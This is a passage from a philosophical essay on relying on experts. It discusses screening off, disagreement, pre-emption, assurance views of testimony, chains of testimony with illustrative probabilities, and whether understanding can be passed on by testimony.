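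### When the hearer has all the evidence

A being who never misread anything would gain nothing from a second reader. This is an example of what philosophers and statisticians call screening off. *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (Weatherson 2009) illustrates it with a detective who wants to know whether a suspect committed a crime. The suspect's fingerprints at the scene are evidence of guilt because they indicate that she was there. But if the detective already knows the suspect was there when the crime happened, her presence screens off the fingerprints, so they add no further evidence of guilt.

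An expert's opinion bears on a question because it indicates what the evidence shows. If a patient has all the evidence her doctor has and assesses it perfectly, she learns nothing more about her heart from his opinion, though she may still learn something about him, such as that he was careful.

Getting all of an expert's evidence is harder than it sounds. A cardiologist who calls a tracing normal may have looked for signs of half a dozen conditions his patient has never heard of. When he shows her the tracing and explains his reasons, he probably won't list every sign he looked for and didn't find.

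Even somebody who did have all the evidence would need to assess it perfectly for the expert's opinion to lose its value. A mathematician who has written a 300-page proof has every line of it in front of her, and a colleague who checks it will add no new line. But his approval should make her more confident, since she may have missed a gap on page 212. Similarly, the inquirer and her cardiologist were looking at the same tracing when his agreement took her from 95 to 99.7 per cent. He gave her evidence that she had read it properly. (If the nurse had put the electrodes in the wrong places, they would both have been misled about her heart, and a hundred more readers would have been misled with them.)

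So an expert's opinion keeps some of its value for anyone who can make mistakes, however much evidence she has. The superior being may not need it if she is free of error as well as ignorance.

The inquirer also has to decide how to treat her own opinion. When she judges that the tracing shows premature contractions, her judgement is evidence for other people, because she is a competent reader. But she would be double counting if she treated the tracing and her judgement of it as two separate pieces of evidence. One solution is that her judgement adds nothing to the evidence she already has from the tracing. The other is that her judgement screens off the tracing, so that once she has made up her mind, her only evidence is that someone of her competence reached this conclusion. Weatherson thinks this second view is false, but that much recent epistemology depends on it.

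Weatherson's main example is Adam Elga's "equal weight" view of disagreement. Suppose the inquirer finds that the cardiologist, whom she considers exactly as reliable as herself, reads the tracing the opposite way. According to Elga, she should now give herself a one-half chance of being right, as she would have before either of them looked. She may not argue that the tracing plainly shows the condition, so he must be a worse reader than she had thought. Weatherson can't see what would be wrong with this argument if she has read the tracing correctly and can see that the cardiologist has misread it. He thinks the best way to rule out the argument would be to say that she may no longer appeal to the tracing once she has made her judgement.

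I think the two-judge calculation partly supports Weatherson, although it gives Elga's answer. It treats the inquirer as a device that outputs "abnormal" and is right 95 per cent of the time. A stranger who knows nothing about hearts has to see her that way. But she can look at the tracing, and if she can point to the beat the cardiologist miscounted, she has no reason to keep treating the two of them as equally likely to be right. If she only feels sure that he made a mistake somewhere, she should remember that he probably feels the same about her. With unlimited time, she can go through the tracing with him beat by beat.

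David Christensen's drug example is harder for Weatherson. A woman solves a simple logic puzzle and then hears that someone has given her a drug that makes most people bad at logic. Christensen thinks she now has some evidence against her answer. Weatherson replies that her premises still entail it, and that the news about the drug could weaken her evidence only if her evidence were nothing more than her own judgement. He is right that the logic hasn't changed. But if a pharmacist works out a dose for a baby and then discovers that somebody has spiked her coffee, she should ask a colleague to redo the sum before she hands over the bottle. Even if her sum was correct, she is in no position to rely on it. She would not need the colleague if she were a perfect reasoner whom no drug could affect.

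For some people, checking is worse than useless. In a paper by Andy Egan and Adam Elga, one of the two, whom they call AE, has such a bad sense of direction that he usually takes the wrong road. Doing the opposite of what he first thought doesn't help, because his second thoughts are just as bad. Egan and Elga conclude that he should have no opinion about which way to turn and should let somebody else navigate. Weatherson thinks that even this argument requires judgements to screen off evidence. He imagines nine experts who agree on an answer, and a tenth person who is usually wrong and agrees with them. A hearer may still believe the nine, because their word is strong evidence and the tenth person's agreement is only weak evidence against it. Weatherson then supposes that the hearer is the tenth person. It would indeed be odd if nine local people told AE to turn left and he had to stop believing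 them because he had come to agree.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Before she is fully trained, the inquirer will often have her own opinion about a tracing when she hears the cardiologist's, and she has to decide what to do with it. Zagzebski thinks that if he is an authority for her, his belief should replace her own reasons rather than add to them. Philosophers call this pre-emption, and Zagzebski takes the idea from Joseph Raz's account of political authority. For Zagzebski, he is an authority for the inquirer if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what he believes than by trying to work it out herself. Arnon Keren agrees about pre-emption and adds that an authority can give other people a duty to believe him in this way, while Zagzebski prefers to speak of what a rational, self-governing person should do.

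The usual argument for pre-emption is based on track records. If the cardiologist is right more often than the inquirer, she will be right most often by always giving his answer. Any compromise between his answers and hers will make her right less often.

Suppose the cardiologist is right 90 per cent of the time, the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand, and his mistakes are independent of hers. As she learns, her accuracy rises from 50 to 90 per cent.

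| Her accuracy | Chance that he is right if they agree | Chance that he is right if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 70% | 95% | 79% |
| 80% | 97% | 69% |
| 90% | 99% | 50% |

In every row but the last, she should give his answer whether or not she agrees with it, as pre-emption recommends. But she shouldn't always be equally confident. If she has discarded her own reasons, she will be 90 per cent sure every time, whereas if she has kept them, she can tell when he is almost certainly right and when he is only probably right. This could affect what she does. For example, a treatment might be worth having only if the chance that she needs it is above 85 per cent. In that case, when her accuracy is 70 per cent, she should accept the treatment if she agrees with him that she needs it, and decline it if she disagrees.

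Good's theorem supports the same conclusion. The inquirer already has her own reasons as evidence, and consulting them uses no resources, so an ideal reasoner can't expect to gain by ignoring them.

Defenders of pre-emption can make the strong reply that hardly anyone is an ideal reasoner. People tend to overrule experts when they feel sure of themselves. A patient might overrule an expert in ten cases out of a hundred, when the expert was right in seven of those ten. If she would have been right ninety times by always deferring to him, she is instead right eighty-six times. Someone with her habits would do better to ignore her own opinion.

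They can also point out that the expert may have already considered her reasons. If she told the cardiologist that her heart flutters after coffee and he took this into account, adding it to his diagnosis would count it twice. The numbers in the table are based on the assumption that his mistakes are independent of hers, so her opinion adds less than they suggest if both opinions rest on the same facts. But a patient may know something her doctor doesn't, such as that she started taking a new cold remedy on Tuesday, and she has no reason to disregard that because of his diagnosis.

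Jennifer Lackey and other critics of pre-emption think that a hearer should weigh an authority's word together with all her other evidence, even if the authority's word usually outweighs the rest. Lackey worries particularly about people who grow up in a corrupt community and have learned to trust the wrong authorities. Suppose the leader of a sect tells his followers that drinking bleach cures fevers. A follower who replaces everything she knew about bleach with her leader's opinion has lost the best evidence that he is a bad authority. Zagzebski could answer that the leader's opinion replaces only the follower's reasons about bleach, and that her reasons for trusting him remain open to question. But people often discover that someone is unreliable because he says something they have excellent reason to think false. It is hard to see how the follower could discover this about her leader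 if she may not use what she knows about bleach to judge his claim.

Lange (2025) reviews these objections in *Epistemic Deference to AI* and thinks they apply even more strongly to AI systems, which are often opaque. He recommends that users treat a system's output as one reason among others and hold back from deferring to it if, for example, they have evidence the system may not have used.

Pre-emption seems to work best as a rule for people who know they are bad at weighing their own opinions against an expert's. The long-lived inquirer needs this rule less, because she can record every disagreement with the cardiologist and see who turned out to be right. She can then use that record to decide how much weight to give her own opinion, which will probably be very little in her first few years.

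### The insult in not believing someone

All of this treats the cardiologist as an instrument that is right 90 or 95 per cent of the time. Some philosophers think this leaves out something important about telling. Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that believing a speaker is different from believing a statement. When a speaker tells somebody something, he openly takes responsibility for its truth, and Moran thinks this gives the hearer a reason to believe it that is unlike ordinary evidence. Philosophers call this position the assurance view of testimony.

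Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, develops the view with an example. A man obviously needs to know the time, and a woman tells him that it is noon. He understands her but doesn't think that her telling him gives him any reason to believe it. Hinchman says that the man has slighted her. If he had merely overheard her tell somebody else that it was noon, and ignored it, he need not have slighted anyone. Hinchman explains that telling a person something invites him to trust you, and a man who only overhears has no such invitation to turn down.

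The woman takes on a responsibility when she invites the man's trust. If somebody challenges him about the time, he is entitled to ask her for a reason to think it is noon, and to complain if she has none. Hinchman traces the idea to J. L. Austin, who compared saying "I know" with making a promise. Both entitle the listener to rely on what was said, and a careless speaker may be responsible for getting the listener into trouble.

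Even if the man had the whole day free and owned a good sundial, the woman could still feel that he had turned her down if he answered "I'd rather find out for myself". If Hinchman is right, people have a reason to accept what others say that doesn't depend on a shortage of time, and the long-lived inquirer has this reason every time somebody speaks to her.

Refusing to believe someone is not always an insult. Hinchman allows that the man may have seen the woman unknowingly bang her watch against a lamp-post, in which case he doubts the watch and not her. In *Testimonial Insult*, Malcolm (2018) gives the example of someone who tells a colleague that they have booked room 10 for a meeting. The colleague doesn't believe it because he has already changed the booking to room 11, but he thinks no worse of the speaker. According to Malcolm, disbelief is insulting only if the hearer's reason for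 it reflects badly on the speaker's honesty or competence. His *How to Insult and Compliment a Testifier* (2018) similarly argues that believing someone is only sometimes a compliment.

Malcolm quotes Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that "It is an insult and it may be an injury not to be believed", and asks whether this gives people a moral reason to believe one another. We have a moral reason to avoid insulting people, and disbelieving them is sometimes an insult, so it seems we sometimes have a moral reason to believe them. Malcolm accepts the argument but thinks such reasons matter less than one might expect. In most cases, the hearer already has good enough evidence to believe the speaker, or the hearer's words and actions can spare the speaker's feelings.

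Anscombe and Malcolm differ on whether a justified refusal to believe someone can be an insult. Anscombe thought that a teacher's irritation at not being believed was usually fair, but that he had no grounds for complaint if what he said was false. Malcolm imagines science students who rightly think their teacher is incompetent. She can't complain that they don't believe her, but he thinks their disbelief still insults her, because science is what she is supposed to know about.

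The long-lived inquirer might say that she insults nobody because she checks everything, including her own work. A customs officer who opens every suitcase isn't accusing any particular traveller of smuggling. This defence is reasonable if she believes people first and checks afterwards. It is less convincing if she gives their word no weight until she has checked, because she then treats everything they tell her as if she had only overheard it. People would mind this from a spouse, even if they may accept it from a customs officer.

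The assurance view has difficulty explaining why an assurance is a reason to think that something is true. Faulkner (2021) points out in *The presumption of assurance* that people also lie and say things they lack the authority to back up. A seller who guarantees a used car gives the buyer someone to complain to, but he doesn't make the engine any sounder. The guarantee is evidence that the engine is sound only if people who sell bad cars are less willing to give guarantees, and that is ordinary evidence about sellers. Faulkner's own answer is that tellings give us reasons because we trust them, and that trust works in the same general way when we rely on evidence instead of an assurance.

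The man who overhears the time is another problem for the view. If the woman is honest and her watch is right, he seems to have just as good a reason to believe that it is noon as the man she told. Only the man she told can complain to her if he misses his train, but he is no more likely to catch it than the man who overheard. Hinchman could say that the two men have different kinds of reason, since one has her word and the other has only evidence. But the difference seems to be more about what she owes each of them than about how likely it is to be noon. Fricker's objection to believing strangers out of respect applies here too.

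So the assurance view is probably right that speakers and hearers owe one another something, but it doesn't show that the inquirer should be more confident in the cardiologist's diagnosis than his record warrants. She can give him what she owes him by listening, believing him as far as his record allows, and telling him if her own reading differs. The superior being will often know the answer before anyone tells her, and then she slights nobody, just as the colleague who changed the booking didn't. But if her friend tells her that he enjoyed the concert and she examines his brain to make sure, he has good reason to be offended.

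## Whether second-hand knowledge is less secure

Suppose the long-lived inquirer has good reasons to believe her cardiologist, and he turns out to be right. She may still feel that reading the tracing herself would have given her something better, perhaps a more secure belief. A belief is insecure if it is likely to be false in the first place, or if its holder is likely to lose it or to keep it after she should have given it up.

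In her 2006 paper, Fricker takes seriously the possibility that second-hand knowledge is less secure. She begins from a principle she treats as an axiom. If someone knows something because she trusted a speaker who told her, then somebody knows it, or once knew it, by some means other than being told. News of a fire can pass through a hundred people, but if the last of them knows about the fire, somebody near the start must have seen the flames, or smelled smoke and correctly inferred that there was a fire.

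The axiom makes testimony derivative, but that doesn't necessarily make it less secure. Someone who inherits a house owns it as fully as the person who built it did, whereas a photocopy of a photocopy is usually fainter than the original. The axiom doesn't settle which of these testimony is more like. Memory is derivative too, since nobody can remember what they never learned, but few people would say they know their wedding date less well because they are remembering it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the comparison with memory is one of the main motives for thinking that testimony can only pass knowledge on and can't create it.

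The person at the start of the chain may also have relied heavily on others. In Hardwig's physics example, D works out how long the particles lived from what her colleagues say about the beam and the trails. Nobody told her the lifespan, so her knowledge satisfies the axiom, even though she never checked the equipment.

There may even be exceptions to the axiom. Graham (2016), in *Testimonial Knowledge*, describes a creationist who has to teach evolution at a public school. She doesn't believe in evolution, but she is conscientious and has read enough to judge fossils like an expert. On a field trip she finds a fossil which proves that ancient humans lived in the area, something nobody knew before. She tells her pupils, who believe her. Graham thinks they now know it, while the teacher doesn't, because she doesn't believe it. If so, the pupils are the first people to know this fact, and they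 learned it by being told.

Defenders of the axiom reply that the pupils must be treating her words as a sign, much as people read a barometer, and that their knowledge is therefore first-hand. Graham answers that they respond to her exactly as they would to a teacher who believed what she said. He seems right, since schoolchildren on a field trip don't usually have a theory about why their teacher's statements match the facts. Still, she had to examine the fossil and judge it correctly, and the pupils' belief is only as good as her examination. The example is consistent with a weaker axiom, which requires someone to have examined the evidence and judged it correctly but not to believe the result.

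Fricker has three worries about testimony besides its being derivative. Anyone who passes a claim along may lie or make a mistake, we come to depend on other people in practice, and we can't tell when new evidence undermines what they told us.

### Five reporters and a hundred steps

Locke thought that when a claim is handed down from one person to another, "each remove weakens the force of the proof". He pointed out that English courts accepted an attested copy of a record but not a copy of that copy, however credible the witnesses to it. In *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, an anonymous article of 1699, the English churchman George Hooper used the arithmetic of compound interest to work out how quickly the proof weakens. If each reporter preserves 100/106 of the certainty he receives, which is how much a sum due in a year is worth today at 6 per cent interest, half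 is left after twelve reporters. If each preserves 100/101, half is left after about seventy.

Suppose, for illustration, that a report passes through five people and each gets it right 95 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent and all five must be right, the chance that the report is still correct at the end is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. Now suppose that someone investigates the same question alone in 100 steps and gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. On the same assumptions, her chance of making no mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Her chance is lower because she has many more steps in which to go wrong, even though she is more careful at each step than any of the reporters.

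This comparison makes testimony look more reliable than it is, because it ignores the chance that the person who first found the answer made a mistake. If that person also needed 100 steps and was no better at them than the solitary investigator, the hearer's chance of being right falls to 77 per cent of 37 per cent, or about 28 per cent. As Locke said, a report can be no more probable than its original source. But people usually consult someone more skilled than they are. If an expert gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, he has about a 90 per cent chance of finishing without a mistake. A hearer five people away then has about a 70 per cent chance of being right, compared with 37 per cent if she investigated the question herself.

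Matheson thinks some novices would be more likely to introduce an error than to find one if they checked a claim themselves, and gives two examples. Stan hears on the radio that Wayne Gretzky had so many assists that he would still be the National Hockey League's all-time leading points scorer without any of his 894 goals. Luna hears the molecular formula of caffeine from a chemist friend. Stan could check by going through the records of every game, and Luna could try to work out the formula from her own measurements.

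I think he is right about Luna but too pessimistic about Stan. Gretzky played 1,487 regular-season games, so even if Stan misread only one record in a thousand, he would have just a 23 per cent chance of a perfect count, but he doesn't need one. Gretzky had 1,963 assists, and the next-highest scorer, Jaromír Jágr, had 1,921 points in all, so Stan can make a few mistakes and still reach the right answer. Luna has no such margin, because one bad measurement can give her the wrong formula. The figure of 37 per cent applies to investigations like hers, in which a single mistake ruins the result.

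### What checking changes

Most careful people check their work when it has a hundred steps. Hume observes in *Of scepticism with regard to reason* that merchants don't rely only on an accountant's skill with a long sum, but arrange their accounts to make the total more reliable than he is. For example, a bookkeeper who adds a table of figures across and then down will notice most mistakes because the two totals will differ.

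Suppose, again only for illustration, that a check of this kind corrects nine out of ten mistakes, both in the solitary investigation and each time someone passes on the report.

| Route | Chance of no mistake, unchecked | Chance of no mistake, checked |
|---|---|---|
| Five reporters, each right 95% of the time | 77% | 98% |
| One investigator, 100 steps, each right 99% of the time | 37% | 90% |

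The check helps the solitary investigator more because she had more mistakes to catch. With good enough checks at each step, she could make a long inquiry as reliable as she liked. Her long life gives her time for them, but she also has to be able to devise checks that aren't based on her own misunderstandings.

Other people are often the easiest source of such checks. Hume says that a mathematician grows more confident each time he runs over his proof, "but still more by the approbation of his friends", and most of all when the learned world agrees. Their approval is testimony, so if a mathematician makes his first-hand conclusion as secure as possible by asking other people about it, part of his confidence will be second-hand.

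Hume also argued that checking our judgments forever ought to destroy our confidence in them. He thought that after judging a question, we should allow for the chance that we judged it badly, then for the chance that we misjudged that chance, and so on until no belief is left. This doesn't follow, because a second look can also show that we overestimated our chance of error. An accountant who thinks he makes ten mistakes a year may check his books and find only two.

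We can check a chain of testimony by asking someone outside it. Hooper was right that a second, independent report can more than make up for a few extra links, but he overestimated how much it adds. He calculated that two agreeing reporters, each with 5/6 of certainty, together give 35/36. This assumes that an unreliable witness leaves us where we were, when a bad witness can mislead us. If the claim is as likely to be true as false beforehand and each witness is independently right five times in six, their agreement gives odds of 25 to 1, not 35 to 1. If we treat each of our five-person chains as a single witness who is right 77 per cent of the time, agreement between two separate chains raises the chance that the claim is true to about 92 per cent.

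It can also mean going back to the start of the chain, which matters in medical writing because articles often misreport their sources. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies that compared medical articles with the sources they cited. It estimated that about 25 per cent of quotations were wrong in some way and about 12 per cent were seriously wrong, though the rates varied a great deal between studies. If a claim passed through five articles and each had a 12 per cent chance of seriously distorting it, it would have only about a 53 per cent chance of arriving without serious distortion. A reader can avoid most of that risk by spending an afternoon looking up the original study, though she still relies on the researchers' testimony about what they measured.

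People who pass on a claim can also correct mistakes in it. A pharmacist who receives a prescription for ten times the normal dose rings the doctor, who finds that he has misplaced a decimal point, and the patient ends up with better information than the doctor first wrote down. Locke's rule that a claim gets weaker each time somebody passes it on is true of people who only repeat what they hear, but experts often check what they hear and correct it.

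Lies are harder to include in this calculation because people don't tell them at random. Graham adapts an example from Robert Nozick in which a father visits his mother in hospital and tells her that her grandson is well. The boy has serious health problems, but the father knows he is fine today. The father would have said the same if the boy were ill, to avoid upsetting her. So the grandmother has a true belief from someone who knows it is true, but she doesn't seem to know it herself. If she had been able to visit the boy, she would have avoided the risk of being lied to. She could also have reduced it by asking someone less anxious to protect her, such as the boy's doctor.

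### Depending on particular people

The worry about dependence is partly practical. If a town's only cardiologist retires, his patients keep the diagnoses he gave them but have nobody to interpret their next ECG. He could also have overcharged them or told them only what suited him. Somebody who had learned cardiology herself would not have faced these risks.

Ahlstrom-Vij replies that not every kind of dependence is unhealthy. He depends on his spouse, for example, and sees nothing wrong with that. We can't all rely on others at once, because someone has to do the research, but he argues that this gives laypeople no reason to stop relying on scientific experts. He thinks the worry must be that our sources might mislead us, or that they might disappear and leave us relying on worse ones.

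A cardiologist who never misleads a patient can still refuse to see her. A town can reduce this risk by having several cardiologists, and self-reliance carries a similar risk. Someone who trusts only her own reading of a heart tracing has no reading she can trust if she goes blind or her memory fails. The long-lived inquirer will outlive every cardiologist she consults, so she has a reason to rely on hospitals and libraries rather than individuals, and perhaps to learn enough to manage between doctors. But this gives her no reason to think that the diagnosis she already has is less likely to be right.

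### Bill and the butter studies

Fricker's remaining worry is that someone who has only been told a conclusion can't tell when new evidence bears on it. Matheson illustrates this with Bill, who believes that butter is healthier than margarine because a reliable source told him so. The source based this claim on a series of studies. Bill then hears that a group of nutrition studies was seriously flawed. His source's studies are in that group, but Bill doesn't know this, so he can't tell that the news undermines his belief. If he had looked into the evidence himself, he could have recognised the studies.

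Bill has a similar problem with evidence that supports his belief. Suppose he comes across a study which found that butter is healthier. He should become more confident only if his source hadn't already taken the study into account, and he doesn't know whether that's the case.

He can still reach a sensible estimate, though. Suppose he was 80 per cent sure that butter is healthier, and the study is three times as likely to have come out this way if that is true as if it isn't. He should then be about 92 per cent sure if his source hadn't counted the study, and 80 per cent sure if she had. If he thinks the two are equally likely, he can settle on about 86 per cent. He does worse than someone who knows what the source had read. He can treat the flawed studies in the same way, lowering his confidence according to how likely he thinks it is that his source relied on them.

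Bill can also ask the expert. She knows which studies she used, and if she is good, she may have heard about their flaws before he did and changed her mind. Bill's belief is least secure if he heard about butter once, twenty years ago, and has never asked again. A patient who sees a cardiologist every year is much better off, because the cardiologist can tell her when the evidence changes, even if she would never have noticed herself.

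Having the evidence isn't enough to solve the problem either. Bill might learn that his source relied on forty studies and that three of them were flawed. If he doesn't know how to judge what the other thirty-seven show, he may give up a belief that is still well supported. Someone who did her own research can also remember her conclusion but forget which studies led to it, and then she knows no more about the evidence for her belief than Bill did at first.

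This is nonetheless the most serious of Fricker's worries, because Bill could be right to trust his source and still miss news that should change his mind. But he has this problem because he heard only the conclusion. If the source had said "butter is healthier, according to these three studies, which all followed nurses for ten years", Bill would have known what to look out for. He would still be relying on her word that the studies exist and say what she claims. Testimony can therefore supply much of what Bill lacks, and experts who want people to keep their beliefs up to date have a reason to give their sources.

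### Ted and his reliable sources

Bill would give up his belief about butter if he understood the news. Ahlstrom-Vij's Ted, who trusts his online sources blindly, seems worse off. Ahlstrom-Vij calls such reliance cognitive outsourcing. He argues that outsourcing "as such" poses no epistemic problem for Ted, meaning that someone could solve any epistemic problem it causes while Ted goes on outsourcing as he does now.

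Ahlstrom-Vij uses two examples to explain what it means to have a problem with something as such. If a computer won't start because its hard drive has crashed, and only a new drive will fix it, there is a problem with the drive as such. If a cook sometimes burns his food, he could turn down the heat, but he could also add oil or stir more often, so there is no problem with the heat as such. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks Ted is like the cook, because better sources would correct his false beliefs without making him less trusting. Finding better sources may even be easier than improving Ted, since Timothy Levine and colleagues report that people are only slightly better than chance at telling when somebody is lying.

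Fricker describes gullibility as a disposition that fails to screen out false testimony. Ted still sounds gullible, but if his sources are reliable, there is little false testimony to screen out. A critic could object that he has merely been lucky. In Graham's example of such luck, soldiers planning a coup order every reporter in the country to announce that the president is dead, whatever happens. The assassination succeeds, and one brave reporter, who saw it, prints the truth because it is the truth. A man who happens to read that reporter's newspaper gets a true story from someone who knows. But he could easily have picked up another paper, and he would have believed it even if the president had survived. Philosophers call such a belief unsafe. Ahlstrom-Vij's answer is to make sure that any other sources Ted might easily have used are reliable too. Schools do this when they find a competent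 substitute for a sick teacher and keep accurate books in the library in case the usual textbook goes missing.

Jennifer Lackey would say that Ted is still insensitive to evidence against his beliefs. In her example, Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said. Kevin truthfully tells Quinn that he, Kevin, is moving to Brooklyn. Lackey denies that Quinn knows this, because no amount of contrary evidence would have stopped him believing it. Ahlstrom-Vij can reply that this matters only if Quinn might easily encounter such evidence, and that we can protect him by making sure Kevin is reliable.

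Ahlstrom-Vij's standard for a problem "as such" is very hard to meet. A man who drives blindfolded could solve his problem by taking off the blindfold, but we could also solve it by clearing every other car, wall and pedestrian out of his way. By this standard, the blindfold as such is not a problem. Ahlstrom-Vij can fairly answer that nobody clears the roads for blindfolded drivers, whereas schools and courts do try to give people reliable information. But then Ted's safety depends on how well schools and courts do this, and he will be the last to notice if they stop.

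Self-reliance does just as well by this standard. People who insist on working everything out for themselves make many mistakes, but better faculties could solve that even if they kept working alone. Fricker's superior being is more or less such a person. So if blind trust isn't a problem as such, neither is refusing to trust anyone, and we have to compare how well each works for people as they are.

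Ahlstrom-Vij also argues that blaming Ted for not investigating his sources would be pointless. If Ted investigated them well, he would find them reliable and carry on as before, and if he did it badly, he might abandon them for worse ones. Either way, he would gain nothing. But we know this only because the example stipulates that the sources are reliable, which Ted doesn't know. A homeowner whose wiring is sound gains nothing from an electrician's inspection, but she can't know that until he has looked. Given what Ted knows, competently checking his sources could well be worthwhile, especially if he had unlimited time.

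This argument rests on Ahlstrom-Vij's assumption that only true belief and the avoidance of error matter epistemically. To test it, imagine that Ted has a sister, Tess, who reads the same sources and has exactly the same beliefs, but who has checked the sources' records and would stop trusting them if they became unreliable. Most people would rather be Tess. Ahlstrom-Vij can explain this preference without giving up his assumption, since in real life sources do become unreliable, and Tess is then more likely to avoid error.

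Suppose that an infallible guardian maintains Ted's sources forever. Tess's vigilance then no longer protects her from anything. She can still give reasons for her beliefs, while Ted can say only that he read his somewhere. Some philosophers would call her beliefs rational and his irrational, and say that this difference matters in itself. Ahlstrom-Vij doubts that it does. He thinks his view can't be absurd, because its implications for people like Ted are plausible and fit what schools and courts already do. This is less convincing than it might be, because schools also try to teach pupils to judge sources. They may do so only to protect pupils from bad sources later, but teachers often seem to value the skill for its own sake.

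His assumption is more plausible if the question is only how secure a belief is, since security means being right and staying right. The guardian keeps Ted's beliefs as secure as anyone's, and Tess's extra reasons don't make hers more secure. But both may believe that butter is healthier than margarine without understanding why, and better sources of the same kind would only give them more conclusions.

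## Whether an expert can give us understanding or moral judgement

Matheson describes an undergraduate called Dana who is struggling with De Morgan's rule in a logic course. One form of the rule lets her replace "not both A and B" with "either not A or not B". Her professor tells her that the rule preserves truth, so it never leads from a true statement to a false one. When she asks why, he says that the two statements are logically equivalent. She believes this too, but she doesn't see it for herself until one night, after thinking about it more on her own.

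Matheson thinks Dana already knew that the rule was sound, because her professor and textbook were very unlikely to both be wrong. That night she gained understanding, which he thinks has value beyond that of knowledge.

Dana could have gained first-hand knowledge earlier and still not understood, because A and B can each be true or false and she could have checked all four cases herself. So the change in her was not just a switch from second-hand to first-hand knowledge.

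| A | B | Not both A and B | Either not A or not B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | false |
| true | false | true | true |
| false | true | true | true |
| false | false | true | true |

The last two columns match, so the rule is sound. A student could fill in this table mechanically and be as sure of the rule as her professor, without understanding why it holds. She might see why only when she thinks of a singer who didn't attend both rehearsals, and realises that he must have missed at least one.

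Checking a claim is different from understanding it. The long-lived inquirer could spend 280 years measuring how long charmed particles last and still not understand why they decay so quickly. If second-hand knowledge is inferior because it comes without understanding, much first-hand knowledge is inferior for the same reason. Still, perhaps experts can give us only knowledge, and we have to get understanding for ourselves.

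### Whether understanding can be passed on

For Zagzebski, understanding something involves seeing how its parts relate to one another and to the whole, and she says we have to do this ourselves. A good teacher can only recreate the conditions in which understanding tends to arise, and hope that it does.

An example from Duncan Pritchard, which Kenneth Boyd (2017) quotes in *Testifying Understanding*, supports her. A father knows that faulty wiring burned his house down, and he tells his young son so when the boy asks. The boy now knows the cause, but he hardly understands why the house burned down, because he has no conception of how wiring could start a fire.

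Alison Hills lists what the boy would need to be able to do to understand the fire. An electrician who understands it can follow someone else's explanation and give one in his own words. If he hears about the wiring, he can infer that a fire was likely, and if he hears about the fire, he can suggest the wiring as the cause. He can also reason in both directions about similar cases, such as an overloaded extension lead in a caravan. The boy can only repeat what his father said. Hills doubts that being told things is usually a good way to acquire such abilities. *On Understanding and Testimony* (Malfatti, 2019) illustrates this line of thought with swimming. Someone may listen carefully to an account of backstroke and believe every word, but she won't be able to do it until she practises in the pool.

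If Zagzebski and Hills are right, Dana has lost nothing by believing her professor. Zagzebski says autonomy matters here only because there is no other way to get understanding, not because an autonomous understander is better than some other kind. The superior being understands far more than a patient who reads a cardiology textbook recommended to her, but she is no more self-reliant, because both have to do their own understanding.

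Boyd thinks testimony can sometimes give people understanding directly. In his main example, a baseball pitcher deliberately throws four bad pitches, which lets the batter walk to first base unopposed. A spectator asks why, and a friend explains that this batter is very good and the next one is poor. A spectator who knows the game well but has never come across the tactic understands it as soon as she hears the explanation, while one who knows almost nothing about baseball may have to puzzle over it for some time.

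Boyd agrees that nobody can do the hearer's grasping for her. But nobody can form her beliefs for her either, and we still think she can get knowledge from testimony. When something is easy for a hearer to understand, she grasps it as she takes in the sentence. Some things are easy for nearly everyone, such as how to play the video game Pong, while others are easy only for people with the right background. An experienced boxer may learn how to fight a left-hander just by hearing that she must counter the left hand instead of the right.

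He accepts that people probably can't acquire an understanding of quantum mechanics this way. His argument therefore works best when one expert talks to another, and less well for the laypeople who depend on experts most. Still, laypeople often have more relevant background than they realise. Suppose a cardiologist tells his patient that her new cold remedy contains a stimulant that affects her heart much as coffee does. She relies on his word about what is in the remedy, but she now understands why her heart has been fluttering and could predict what would happen if she took the remedy with a double espresso.

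Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, thinks that those who deny that understanding can be passed on have too simple a picture of testimony, in which one person says something is so and the other believes it. Experts also explain things, using comparisons and answering questions. For example, there is a story that Alfred Hitchcock taught people what suspense is by describing two bombs, each hidden beneath a table. The bomb that goes off merely surprises the audience, while the one that never goes off keeps them in suspense.

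Hazlett also denies that understanding consists of abilities. He thinks the ability to explain climate change, for example, results from understanding it. And people can acquire some abilities just by listening. The chef Jacques Pépin teaches cooks to test whether meat is done by touching the thumb to each finger and feeling the muscle below the thumb. The muscle feels like rare meat when the thumb touches the index finger, and like well-done meat when it touches the little finger. A cook who hears this can use the test the first time she fries a steak. This is a good answer to the swimming example, though the test probably works because she already knows how to press things and compare how they feel.

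Hazlett points out that someone in the boy's position could naturally say either that he doesn't really know why the house burned down, or that he does understand why but doesn't get how the fire started. Hazlett may be right that ordinary speech doesn't separate "know" and "understand" as neatly as philosophers do. But whichever word we use, the boy lacks something that the electrician has, and his father's sentence didn't give it to him.

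Malfatti finds Boyd convincing about the easy cases, but is more interested in why some explanations work and others don't. On her account, a person understands a fact when it fits in with the rest of what she believes. It may fail to fit because nothing she believes would have led her to expect it, because it contradicts something she believes, or because it isn't connected to anything. Dana seems to have had the last problem. "They are logically equivalent" gave her another sentence to believe, while a remark about rehearsals would have linked the rule to something she had known since childhood. On this account, a good explainer needs to know about his listener as well as his subject. A professor can ask his students what puzzles them, which the author of a textbook has to guess. In *Epistemic Authority and the Transmission of Understanding*, Malfatti and Johannes Findl argue that a speaker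 can pass understanding on to a hearer, though under conditions quite different from those for passing on knowledge.

Both sides agree that teachers help and that the student has to do some of the thinking herself. They disagree mainly about how much she must do before her understanding no longer counts as gained through testimony. For anyone uneasy about relying on experts, this dispute matters less than the fact that a good explanation can make her less dependent on the person who gave it. Once Dana sees why De Morgan's rule holds, she can keep using it even if she discovers that her professor was a fraud.

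### Deferring now and working it out later

Dana kept believing her professor while she tried to see for herself. Matheson thinks she was right to, because the reasons for thinking about a question count only against deferring and doing nothing more. He quotes Nathan King, who says autonomy "requires thinking for ourselves, not by ourselves". A novice can accept the experts' answer and then try to work out why it is right, or she can think first, consult the experts, and revise her answer if it differs from theirs. Matheson compares the novice to an amateur baker who has Martha Stewart in the kitchen. If the dessert has to be good, Stewart should make the one that is served, but the amateur can still try the recipe.

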